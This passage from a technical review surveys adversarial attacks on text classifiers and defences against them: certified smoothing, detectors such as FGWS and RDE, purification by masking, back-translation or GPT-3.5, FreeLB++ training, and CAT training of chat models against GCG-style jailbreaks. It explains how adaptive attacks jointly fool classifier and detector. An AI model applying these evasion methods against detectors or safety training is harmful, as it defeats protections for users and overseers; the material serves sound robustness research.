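Voting over random copies can also prove robustness, in a method called randomised smoothing. If an attacker's change barely affects which copies the defence is likely to make, it can't affect the vote much either.

For SAFER, the proof depends on how much the lists of related words overlap. Let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and the list for any synonym that the attacker may use in its place, where 1 means that the lists are identical. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the votes can move by more than

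$$q_X = 1 - \prod_i q_i$$

The prediction is safe if the correct label leads by more than $2q_X$. If two words each have 95% overlap, the lead must exceed 19.5 percentage points. Fourteen such words would require a lead of more than 100 points, which is impossible. SAFER can still certify long reviews because many words belong to small groups of synonyms. All the words in such a group share the same list, so their overlap is 100% and swapping one for another doesn't change the vote.

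With BERT, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% accuracy on IMDB even if an attacker changes every word, provided each replacement is on the agreed synonym list. Longer lists of random replacements overlap more but also damage the text more. With a smaller network, certified accuracy was 65.6% for lists of up to 20 words and 81.2% for up to 100, but it fell to 65.1% for up to 1,000 because clean accuracy had dropped to 67.5%.

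The certificate doesn't conflict with the much lower accuracy that Li and colleagues measured on IMDB, because it doesn't cover their attacks or their version of the defence. Their attacks could use words outside SAFER's list, and their version averaged the scores of only 16 copies, whereas the proof applies to votes.

RanMASK's guarantee allows any replacement word but covers far fewer changes. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK typically certifies predictions against five changed words on AG News when it masks 90% of the text. The chance that a copy hides all five is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, so the attack can move any label's share of the votes by at most 41 percentage points. As with SAFER, the prediction is safe if the correct label leads by more than twice that, or about 82 points. Clean accuracy was 91.1% at this masking rate, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking. Huang and colleagues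 found that RanMASK typically certified only one or two changes on IMDB.

Attacks in Li and colleagues' benchmark can change far more words, about 13 on AG News and 20 on IMDB. At 5% masking, the setting that gained most from voting, 95% of copies still show any given changed word, so no lead in the vote would be large enough for a guarantee. *RobustMask* (2025) nevertheless extends the approach beyond classifiers, using random masking to certify models that rank texts.

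Noise in hidden layers can support a certificate too, but it covers distances between vectors instead of numbers of words. In the standard version for continuous inputs, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ guarantees the prediction within a radius of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_a) - \Phi^{-1}(p_b)\right)$$

where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of the two most likely labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Moon and colleagues extend this to noise in several layers, with the radius measured between word embeddings. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a reworded text will fall inside it.

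## Detection and purification defences under adaptive attack

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a step before it. A detector flags suspicious texts, which the service can reject or correct. A purification defence rewrites the text before classifying it, to undo the attacker's changes. Both can do well on adversarial examples made earlier against the undefended classifier, but much worse when the attack can query the whole system.

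### How FGWS detects an altered text

Many attacks replace common words with rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, turned this habit into a detector, FGWS, which works in four steps:

1. It finds every word in the text that is rarer in the training data than a threshold $\delta$.
2. For each of these words, it collects WordNet synonyms and neighbours from word embeddings, and picks the most frequent one.
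3. It makes the swap if the new word is more frequent than the old one.
4. It classifies the text before and after the swaps, and flags it if the confidence in the first prediction has fallen too far.

If $X$ is the text, $X'$ the version after the swaps and $y$ the label predicted for $X$, FGWS flags the text when

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma$$

In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". A RoBERTa classifier rated the original 99.9% positive and the altered version 56.3% negative. The FGWS defence changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet", and the classifier's confidence in "negative" dropped to about 0.1%.

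FGWS detected 76.4% of pre-generated PWWS adversarial examples from IMDB and wrongly flagged 9.3% of ordinary reviews. Classifying the adversarial examples after FGWS substituted words in them raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%.

An attacker who knows about FGWS can avoid rare words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues restricted attacks to replacements as frequent as the original words. This made the attacks much weaker, because few candidates remained. But an attacker can also evade FGWS with a less frequent replacement, as long as it is common enough for FGWS to leave it alone or has a frequent synonym that also misleads the classifier.

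### Letting the attack query the detector

In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) ran five attacks on the classifier combined with each of two detectors, FGWS and their own RS&V. RS&V makes 25 copies of a text, replaces 60% of the words in each with random synonyms (skipping the most common words), and adds up the classifier's raw scores for each label across the copies. If the label with the highest total differs from the original prediction, RS&V flags the text and returns that label instead.

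The table gives accuracy on AG News for a small convolutional network. In the static tests, the attacks had targeted the bare classifier.

| Attack | No defence | FGWS, static | FGWS, targeted | RS&V, static | RS&V, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| Particle swarm | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
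| TextFooler | 24.8% or 34.8% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| Label-only | 41.9% | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

The paper gives two figures for the undefended model under TextFooler. The lower one matches the average printed beside it, so the higher one, 34.8%, is probably a misprint.

Under the other four attacks, FGWS's gain over no defence fell from 33–40 points to 5–9 points. Wang, Xiong and He suggest that the attacks could easily evade FGWS by using common words. FGWS kept more of its benefit under TextFooler, with a gain of 26 points if the lower baseline is right.

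RS&V's accuracy hardly changed, but it may be less robust than it looks. It returns the copies' label whether or not the copies agree with the original prediction, so the detection step has no effect on the accuracies in the table. As a classifier, RS&V is a random ensemble much like SAFER.

RS&V also draws its synonyms from WordNet and counter-fitted embeddings, the sources that PWWS and TextFooler use. In the TextDefender benchmark, SAFER kept only 46.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler, even when it used the attacker's synonym list. The models and attack limits differed, but RS&V's 85.0% is surprisingly high for a method so similar to SAFER.

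Wang, Xiong and He suggest that RS&V's randomness makes it harder for an attack to find effective changes. A stronger test would therefore average the outputs of repeated queries, with a larger query budget.

### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

If the service rejects flagged texts, the attacker has to satisfy two conditions at once. Let $m(x')$ be the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other label, so that a negative value means an error. Let $s(x')$ be the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ the score at which it flags a text. The altered text must pass the usual constraints and also satisfy

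$$m(x') < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad s(x') < \tau$$

A standard attack lowers only $m$, and may choose words that raise $s$. An adaptive attack can instead look for the text that minimises

$$\max\big(m(x'),\; \lambda\,(s(x') - \tau)\big)$$

where $\lambda > 0$ puts the two quantities on a similar scale. The attack succeeds once this value is negative. If the service reveals only its final decision, a label-only attack can treat every rejection as a failure.

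Yoo and colleagues tried a simpler adaptation against RDE, their density-based detector. RDE takes the classifier's internal representation of each training text and compresses it from 768 numbers to 100. It then fits a multivariate normal distribution to each class, excluding outliers. It flags a new text as suspicious if the text is improbable under the distribution for its predicted class.

Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text near the boundary between two classes, where ordinary texts are scarce. The adapted attacks continued until the classifier was more than 90% confident in the wrong label, moving the text closer to ordinary members of that class. The table gives each detector's AUC on IMDB.

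| Attack and model | RDE, standard attack | RDE, adapted attack | FGWS, standard attack | FGWS, adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler, BERT | 97.7% | 94.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 98.6% | 92.9% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS, BERT | 95.2% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 97.2% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 95.3% |

RDE got worse in all four tests, while FGWS got slightly better, probably because the adapted attacks replaced more words. In the last row, FGWS overtook RDE. An attack adapted to one detector can be easier for another to detect, so evaluators need to adapt the attack separately to each detector they compare.

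Yoo and colleagues recovered part of the loss by fine-tuning the classifier on 80 adversarial examples that RDE had detected earlier. In the last row, this raised RDE's AUC from 92.0% to 94.5%.

The test was mild because the adapted attacks did not target RDE's score. Yoo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could easily evade RDE by attacking the score directly. They approximated such an attacker by raising the confidence in the wrong label to 99%. The resulting texts evaded RDE but had more grammatical errors and were less fluent and less similar to the originals. A direct attack on the score might need fewer changes, since raising confidence in the wrong label only indirectly moves the score into the normal range.

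The same adaptation would be a good test of MLMD, a detector that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*. MLMD hides each word in turn, has RoBERTa suggest three replacements, and counts how often the classifier's label stays the same. It treats a text as suspicious if the label changes often. On an even mix of ordinary AG News items and finished TextFooler examples against BERT, MLMD classified 98.3% correctly, compared with 87.8% for FGWS. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high detection rate for TextFooler to its texts lying close to the boundary between labels. An attack that continued past the boundary could remove that advantage.

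### Stricter attacks and missed detections

FGWS also catches fewer examples from attacks with stricter similarity constraints. The table shows static results from Yoo and colleagues for BERT on AG News, with each detector set to flag 10% of ordinary texts. The last column is the attack's success rate multiplied by the share of successes that FGWS missed.

| Attack | Success rate without a detector | Caught by FGWS | Caught by RDE | Fooled BERT and passed FGWS |
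| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 81% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 14% |
| PWWS | 57% | 91.0% | 88.7% | 5% |
| BAE | 14% | 64.3% | 96.6% | 5% |
| TFAdjusted | 5% | 63.8% | 98.2% | 2% |

Yoo and colleagues attribute the drop for BAE and TFAdjusted to FGWS's reliance on rare words. This explanation is doubtful for BAE, because Hauser and colleagues found that its replacements on AG News were even rarer than TextFooler's. Another possible reason is that BAE's replacements are often not synonyms of the original word, so swapping one for its own most frequent synonym doesn't restore the original meaning.

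The attack whose examples are hardest to detect can be less dangerous than others if it rarely succeeds. FGWS missed more than a third of TFAdjusted's successful examples, but TFAdjusted succeeded so rarely that only about 2% of its attempts both fooled BERT and escaped detection. About 14% of TextFooler's attempts did both, even though TextFooler did not adapt to the detector.

### Why the false-alarm rate belongs in the result

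A detector that flags every text catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The share of flagged texts that are adversarial also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a site receives 10,000 reviews, 100 of them adversarial, and FGWS performs as it did against PWWS on IMDB. It would catch about 76 of the adversarial reviews and wrongly flag about 921 of the others, so only about 8% of the flagged reviews would be adversarial. On an even mix of ordinary and adversarial texts, by contrast, FGWS had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 82.3%.

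A detector set to raise fewer false alarms also catches fewer adversarial examples. When Mozes and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate to 1% or 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the adversarial examples on IMDB, depending on the attack and the limit.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does with the flagged text. A service that rejects 10% of ordinary texts can handle at most 90% of them correctly. A service that instead classifies flagged texts with FGWS's word swaps applied may lose very little, since those swaps lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2, a set of short film-review texts.

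An adaptive evaluation should fix the detection threshold before the attack starts and report the false-alarm rate at that threshold. AUC can't replace this rate because it combines results from all thresholds, including some that would reject far too many ordinary texts.

### Masking and refilling

In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) use a masked language model, BERT, to rewrite the text. The defence works as follows:

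1. It makes ten copies of the text.
2. It blanks out random words in each copy and inserts extra blanks between words.
3. BERT fills in the blanks, which may remove some of the attacker's words or change the context around them.
4. The classifier scores each refilled copy, and the defence averages the confidence scores.

The same BERT model fills the blanks and classifies the text, and it is trained partly on adversarially perturbed embeddings. For a targeted evaluation, Li, Song and Qiu ran standard attacks on the complete system. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler.

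| Dataset | Candidates per word | No defence | Purification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB | 12 | 20.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDB | 50 | 2.8% | 51.0% |
| AG News | 12 | 32.8% | 61.5% |
| AG News | 50 | 19.4% | 34.9% |

On IMDB, the defence scored 30 points lower when the attack used a longer candidate list. Li, Song and Qiu attribute the drop to long lists damaging the meaning of the text. That is plausible, since most of the 50 candidates are poor synonyms, but a longer list also gives the attack more chances to find words that still mislead the classifier after refilling. Human ratings of the successful examples at both list sizes would help to separate the two effects.

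A smaller test on 100 IMDB reviews, with 12 candidates per word, shows how much the repetition matters. The undefended model kept 10% accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training | One refilled copy | Several copies, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifier and word-filling model | 20% | 72% |
| One model trained for both tasks | 45% | 76% |
| One model with adversarial training | 63% | 86% |

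Chance errors may explain part of a single copy's weakness. Evaluators can rule them out by submitting each finished text several more times.

Averaging over more copies brought no further improvement. Li, Song and Qiu suspect that smoother scores help the attack detect small differences between candidates. If so, noise in the scores provided some of the protection.

An adaptive attack has to include the rewriting step in its search. It can use expectation over transformation, which scores each candidate text by the classifier's average confidence in the correct label over many random rewrites. The similarity and grammar constraints apply only to the candidate, which is the text people read. Running TextFooler on the complete system already sends every candidate through purification, but with only ten rewrites per candidate the scores remain noisy. An attacker with a copy of the system can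 average over many more.

### Back-translation

Back-translation rewrites a text by translating it into another language and back. Wang and colleagues applied back-translation to BERT's inputs on SST-2, first to the finished adversarial texts and then to every query during the attack. They also tested random synonym replacement. SCPN is an attack that paraphrases whole sentences.

| Attack | No defence | Back-translation after the attack | Back-translation during the attack |
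| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 72.1% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 54.1% | 8.5% |
| SCPN | 71.8% | 81.9% | 72.8% |

Back-translation gave no protection against TextFooler or BERT-Attack once they could query the system. It still helped against DeepWordBug's typing errors, but that may be because a spelling checker ran before the translation.

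Wang and colleagues compared back-translation with random synonym replacement, random adverb insertion, and having a language model replace part of the sentence. Back-translation had the highest average accuracy over the four attacks when applied to finished adversarial examples (71.2%), but the lowest when applied during the attack (43.8%). The other three methods all had higher accuracy during the attack than after it.

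Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the translator being another neural network, which an attack can also fool. Another explanation also fits the results. The other three methods make random changes that disturb the scores from one query to the next, while a translator probably produces much the same output each time. Back-translation would then be the only one of the four that doesn't hide the signal guiding the attack's search, and the results for the other three would overstate their robustness.

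### MaskPure and the choice of vote

*MaskPure* uses much the same mask-and-refill method as Li, Song and Qiu, with 11 copies and 30% of each text masked. It uses separate models to fill the blanks and to classify, and needs no adversarial training. The targeted evaluation compared averaged scores and vote shares with a third rule, which reports 100% confidence in the winning label, whatever the margin. The table gives accuracy on AG News.

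| Method | TextFooler, 12 candidates | TextFooler, 50 candidates | DeepWordBug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 29.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Averaged scores | 63.9% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Vote shares | 76.3% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| Winner reported as 100% | 85.8% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

The first two rules differ in the same way as averaging and voting did with SAFER and RanMASK, and the third gives an attacker even less information. Under the third rule, if nine of the 11 copies vote "sports" and a swap reduces this to six, the reported confidence stays at 100%. TextFooler therefore has no change in confidence to guide its search until the winning label changes.

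Changing the rule changed the result against 50 candidates by 30 points. As with SAFER, the rules probably give most texts the same label, so 53.5% is the safer of the two extremes, although a stronger attack could lower it. The paper takes the results as a reason to develop attacks that work against majority votes. Evaluators could start with a label-only attack.

MaskPure also comes with a certificate, but at 30% masking it typically covers only one changed word on AG News.

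### Rewriting with a large language model

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite existing TextFooler examples before BERT classified them. The evaluation was static because the attack never queried the system with the rewriting step in place. With 50 candidate substitutes per word, BERT's accuracy on AG News was 81.3%.

The prompt for that result included the correct label and asked for a sentence that the classifier would label correctly. A real defence can't do this, because if it already knew the label, it wouldn't need a classifier. Accuracy was 78% without the instruction to correct the classification, and 52.7% when the prompt only asked for a paraphrase. Of the three prompts, only the paraphrase prompt certainly gives GPT-3.5 no information about the label, so its result is the most relevant to a deployed system.

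Moraffah and colleagues compare their 81.3% accuracy with the 34.9% that Li, Song and Qiu reported for masked-language-model purification. But the lower figure comes from a targeted evaluation, in which TextFooler could search for texts that still fooled BERT after purification. This difference also affects how much a longer candidate list lowers accuracy. When the list grew from 12 candidates to 50, the accuracy of the GPT-3.5 defence fell by only about two points, from 83.6%, while the targeted result for masked-language-model purification fell by 27 points.

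When GPT-3.5 rephrased attacked texts, it often left the attacker's words in place. TextFooler had changed a police force's "fraud squad chief" to "deception battalion massa", which made the classifier label a science and technology story as world news. GPT-3.5's rewrite kept "deception battalion massa", but the classifier then chose the correct topic with 99.4% confidence. The attack depended on the rest of the sentence, and rephrasing that was enough to break it. An attacker who could query the full system would look for wording that still fools the classifier after rephrasing.

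Rewriting can also introduce errors, so evaluations of a purification defence need to report accuracy on ordinary texts after rewriting, which is the equivalent of a detector's false-alarm rate. Moraffah and colleagues report that BERT is 95.1% accurate on ordinary texts, but only for texts that GPT-3.5 had not rewritten.

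## What must be shown before an embedding-trained model is called robust

Embedding-space adversarial training changes only how developers train a model. The trained model processes input text without altering it and always gives the same text the same scores, so random noise or a rewriting step can't explain a gain in measured robustness. This makes the published gains more credible than those of many other defences, but not conclusive, because training can still weaken the signal that guides an attack's search.

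### The case for FreeLB++

FreeLB, introduced by Zhu and colleagues, perturbs the embeddings of each batch of training texts in several steps. It starts with a small random change. At each step, it computes a parameter adjustment that would reduce the model's error and a direction to move the embeddings that would increase it. It saves the adjustment and moves the embeddings a fixed distance in that direction. If the total change to a text's embeddings exceeds a limit, FreeLB shrinks the change to fit. After the last step, it averages the saved adjustments and updates the parameters once. The model therefore learns from every perturbation, whereas PGD training uses only the last one.

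Zhu and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary texts with FreeLB, which raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Li and colleagues tested FreeLB as a defence, along with FreeLB++, their version that removes the limit and uses more steps. The table gives BERT's accuracy on unaltered texts and under three attacks.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
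| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | Standard | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News | FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| AG News | FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |
| IMDB | Standard | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB | FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| IMDB | FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ improved on standard training in every column, including clean accuracy. The gain in clean accuracy is unusual, because adversarial training can lower an image classifier's clean accuracy by 10 points or more, as Zhu and colleagues note. FreeLB++ also needs no synonym list, so it can't have benefited from using the same list as the attacker.

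### Larger perturbations and more steps

Li and colleagues varied the limit on the perturbation's norm, its total length across all the words in a text. The table shows BERT's accuracy on AG News.

| Limit | PGD: TextFooler | PGD: BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | FreeLB: TextFooler | FreeLB: BERT-Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
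| 1 | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |
| None | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

PGD and FreeLB had almost the same accuracy under TextFooler with no limit on perturbation size, so the size seems to matter more than FreeLB's way of averaging the adjustments.

A limit of 1 gave the same results as no limit, probably because no perturbation ever became that long. If each step moves the embeddings a distance $\alpha$ and the starting perturbation is $\delta_0$, then after $t$ steps

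$$\|\delta_t\| \le \|\delta_0\| + t\alpha$$

Without a limit on the perturbation's size, the number of steps determines how far it can reach. Under attack, FreeLB++ was most accurate with 30 steps, and PGD without the size limit was most accurate with 10. Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both.

Li and colleagues suggest that training with few steps covers only a small region around each text, so a strong attack can find texts outside it. With too many steps, the perturbed embeddings no longer resemble the original text, and training on them harms the model.

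This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. The team writes that clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise with the limit, but for FreeLB, clean accuracy ended half a point lower and accuracy under BERT-Attack did not rise. Adding steps also gives FreeLB++ both larger perturbations and more perturbed versions of each text to learn from. Using more but shorter steps, so that $t\alpha$ stays the same, would separate the two effects.

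The choice of 30 steps also calls for caution, because a developer who picks the step count with the highest accuracy under TextFooler may pick a model that is only harder for TextFooler to search. This happened with DDi-AT, where the setting that looked best before recalibration was the worst afterwards.

### Where the gains shrink

On AG News, FreeLB++ was 20 points more accurate than FreeLB under TextFooler but two points less accurate under BERT-Attack. Sampling error could explain the two-point difference but not the disappearance of the 20-point gain. The lowest accuracy was 31.6% for FreeLB and 41.8% for FreeLB++, so the worst case improved by 10 points.

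One possible reason is that BERT-Attack's replacements lie further from the original word in the model's own embeddings than the other two attacks' replacements do. BERT-Attack's replacements also often change the meaning, in which case the model may be right to change its answer. Neither explanation accounts for the result on IMDB, where FreeLB++ beat FreeLB by 18 points under BERT-Attack.

Raina and colleagues found that FreeLB's benefit varied widely between datasets. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy with standard training and then with FreeLB.

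| Dataset | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 31.6% → 44.1% | 42.3% → 58.1% | 46.2% → 54.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 17.8% → 19.5% | 20.4% → 24.6% | 20.1% → 24.5% |
| Tweets labelled by emotion | 5.8% → 4.9% | 11.8% → 10.2% | 8.3% → 5.5% |

The gain of 1.7 points on Rotten Tomatoes under TextFooler is no larger than the variation between training runs. On the tweets, FreeLB made the model slightly less accurate under all three attacks.

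This study differs from Li and colleagues' in its model, datasets and attack limits, so any of these might explain the weaker results. It also used only five training steps. The perturbation started at a length of up to 0.05 and grew by at most 0.03 per step, so it could not exceed 0.20, and the stated limit of 1.0 never applied. This made the method closer to FreeLB++ with few steps than to the original FreeLB.

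A third study helps narrow down the cause. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) retrained BERT with 30-step FreeLB++ and used attack limits close to those of Li and colleagues.

| | Li and colleagues | Raina and colleagues | Formento and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | BERT | DeBERTa | BERT |
| Method | FreeLB++, 30 steps on AG News | FreeLB, 5 steps | FreeLB++, 30 steps |
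| Most words changed | 30% on AG News | No limit for TextFooler | 30% |
| Gain under TextFooler, AG News | 32.4 points | 12.5 points | 22.4 points |
| Gain under TextFooler, one-sentence film reviews | – | 1.7 points | 2.6 points |

FreeLB++ did little to improve robustness on one-sentence reviews when tested with the same model and similar attack constraints as Li and colleagues used. The dataset seems to matter more than the model or the attack's constraints. Under TextBugger, accuracy on these reviews fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Clean accuracy also dropped, by nearly two points on the reviews and by three on SST-2.

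Text length may explain the pattern, because one word matters more in a short text. FreeLB++ helped greatly on IMDB, which also contains film reviews, though much longer ones, while FreeLB did not help on tweets. This is only a guess, because none of these studies varied length alone.

### Where the perturbed embeddings land

To see what FreeLB++ trains on, Formento and colleagues converted perturbed embeddings into the nearest words. After many steps, the changes included "Next up could be his No. 1 ranking" becoming "up xiao ko. No. 1 ranking to won". The perturbation follows the direction that most increases the model's error, with no constraint that favours synonyms.

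The example may exaggerate the problem, because the team reports using a step size of 5 for it, compared with 0.03 in Raina and colleagues' experiments. TextFooler's version of the same news item is not a good standard for comparison, since it replaced "majors", in the golf sense, with "commandant". But Formento and colleagues observed that training with too many steps, which often turned words into other words, reduced robustness.

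The opposite problem is that real word swaps can lie outside the region that training covers. Formento and colleagues describe a swap as a much larger move than a typical training perturbation. Several swaps are larger still, because the norm covers the whole text. If an attack replaces $n$ words and each replacement's embedding is a distance $d$ from the original, the total change is

$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{n d^2} = d\sqrt{n}$$

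If each swap moves its word's embedding by a distance $d$, TextFooler's average of about nine swaps on AG News has a combined Euclidean length of $3d$. With Raina and colleagues' step size, 30 steps could reach a length of 0.95, which would cover nine swaps only if $d$ were about 0.32 or less.

The limit on perturbation length also has no fixed meaning, because training changes the embeddings. If they grow, a perturbation of the same length becomes smaller relative to them. Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings to prevent this, but Zhu and colleagues did not require normalisation.

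Perturbing existing embeddings also doesn't directly represent an insertion or deletion, which changes the number of words and shifts the position of every later word. A typing error can have a similar effect, because BERT may split the misspelled word into several pieces.

Much of FreeLB++'s resistance to word swaps must therefore come from generalisation beyond the region it trained on, unless the attacks are failing for another reason. Training a model to react weakly to small changes could stop harmless rewordings from changing its predictions. It could also make TextFooler's deletion test less informative, so that the attack misses word combinations that would still fool the model.

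### An adapted test

Evaluators can test these explanations by giving the attacker full access to the trained model and taking six steps. They should run the same steps on a model with standard training and count a text as robust only if it survives all of them.

| Step | What it helps to rule out | Tests so far on FreeLB or FreeLB++ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalibrate the confidence scores | A gain that comes from extreme confidence | FreeLB only |
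| Search over real words with gradients | A gain that comes from a misleading word ranking | FreeLB++, on short texts |
| Add examples made against other models | A search that fails because the defended model misdirects it | FreeLB only |
| Widen the word lists and kinds of edit | Robustness to only one attack's changes | Several attacks, but no longer word lists |
| Raise the budget until results level off | A defence that only slows the search | None in these studies |
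| Have people check the successes | Counting correct answers as errors | None in these studies |

When Raina and colleagues recalibrated their FreeLB model on Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 19.5%, so its small gain in robustness was not due to extreme confidence. But FreeLB did show false robustness when they added gradient normalisation. The result therefore can't be assumed to hold for other training setups, and FreeLB++ with 30 steps needs its own recalibration test.

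In the same experiments, training at a high temperature raised accuracy after recalibration to 25.2% with FreeLB and 26.8% without it. On this dataset, FreeLB's embedding perturbations added no measurable robustness beyond that of high-temperature training, a much simpler change.

**Gradient-guided search.** *TextGrad* (2022) introduces an attack that assigns probabilities to the positions it might change and the words it might insert. It uses gradients to adjust all these probabilities together, while testing real texts drawn from them. The attack uses the model's raw logits, so rounding of extreme confidence scores doesn't hide its signal. The paper tests BERT models trained with FreeLB without its norm limit, which is essentially FreeLB++. The table shows attack success rates, so lower is better for the defence. RTE is an entailment dataset.

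| Attack | SST-2: standard | SST-2: FreeLB, no limit | RTE: standard | RTE: FreeLB, no limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 56.1% | 23.8% | 45.5% | 46.9% |
| TextFooler | 82.8% | 72.0% | 59.6% | 63.4% |
| Greedy search with TextGrad's candidates | 87.8% | 78.6% | 60.7% | 68.9% |
| TextGrad | 93.5% | At least 89% | 71.9% | 78.1% |

On SST-2, the defence appeared to cut TextFooler's success rate by 11 points, but it cut TextGrad's by less than five. The greedy attack used the same candidate words as TextGrad and did at least 10 points worse on the defended model, so the search method probably explains much of the difference. On RTE, the defended model was easier to fool than the standard one, but the percentages are consistent with samples of fewer than 200 texts, so the increase could be due to chance.

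Access to gradients is not enough to make an attack a reliable test of robustness. HotFlip uses gradients, yet its success rate on SST-2 fell by more than half. It estimates the effect of a swap from the gradient at the current text, which is accurate only for small moves. Embedding-space training flattens the model's response to those small moves, but a real word swap is much larger.

*TextGrad* reports tests of defended models only on SST-2 and RTE. The most important missing test is therefore the same kind of attack on AG News and IMDB, where FreeLB++ has its largest gains.

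AdvGLUE already tested ordinary FreeLB on transferred examples, and FreeLB scored almost the same as plain RoBERTa. Evaluators could test FreeLB++ on AG News with examples that fooled a standard BERT, ordinary FreeLB and PGD. Models trained similarly to FreeLB++ may be the best sources because they are likely to share its weaknesses.

**More words and other edits.** Existing tests of FreeLB and FreeLB++ include typing errors and several sources of synonyms. They typically try at most 50 replacements per word, a limit that Li and colleagues chose by attacking an undefended BERT. Formento and colleagues' results show that testing a defended model may require a longer list. Their defence, SemRoDe, trains BERT to represent original and attacked texts in similar ways. On one-sentence reviews, doubling the list from 50 to 100 candidates lowered SemRoDe's accuracy under TextFooler from 39.4% to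 32.6%, while the standard model's fell only from 13.8% to 12.0%. Increasing the list to 150 lowered neither any further.

Evaluators could also measure how far each successful attack moves the embeddings. If nearly all of these attacks move them farther than the distance used in training, the method works within that distance, but the distance is too small. If many stay within it, the training search missed harmful perturbations close to the original text.

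An embedding-trained model should be tested against an attack with a larger search budget. When Formento and colleagues also replaced TextFooler's search with full greedy search, SemRoDe's accuracy fell from about 39% to 27.4%. A model trained directly on TextFooler's examples kept only 12.6%, barely more than the standard model's 10.2%. FreeLB++ could lose a similar share of its advantage, but the team did not run this test on it. The extra computation is not a good reason to omit the test, since training FreeLB++ took almost 13 times as long as standard training in the same study.

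People need to check whether the adversarial examples are valid, because invalid ones can distort the comparison between two models as well as each model's score. On AG News, Li and colleagues' figures imply that TextFooler fooled the standard BERT on about 745 of 1,000 texts and FreeLB++ on about 439, a reduction of 41%. Suppose people accepted half of the examples that fooled the standard model but only a quarter of those that fooled FreeLB++, because the attack had to make stranger changes. The number of valid failures would then fall from about 373 to 110, a reduction of 71%. If people instead accepted a larger share of the FreeLB++ examples than of the standard model's, the real reduction would be smaller than 41%.

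The published evidence supports the claim that FreeLB++ makes BERT considerably harder for several standard attacks to fool on AG News and IMDB, but not the claim that embedding-trained models are robust to rewording in general. Results on short texts already count against the general claim, and the evidence doesn't yet include the strongest tests on longer texts.

### Language models trained on perturbed embeddings

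Developers of chat models have also adopted training on perturbed embeddings, because searching for harmful prompts during training takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) asked in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* whether robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to real text prompts.

The training method CAT uses harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. It finds small changes to the request's embeddings that make the harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations because its training objective discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

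CAT caps each token's perturbation at between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's token embeddings. An attacker who adds a long string to a request changes the input very differently, so the training may not help. Xhonneux and colleagues still report large improvements on five models against GCG and two attacks that produce more varied prompts. Some models resisted every attempt by at least one of the attacks. CAT required 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG's text attacks.

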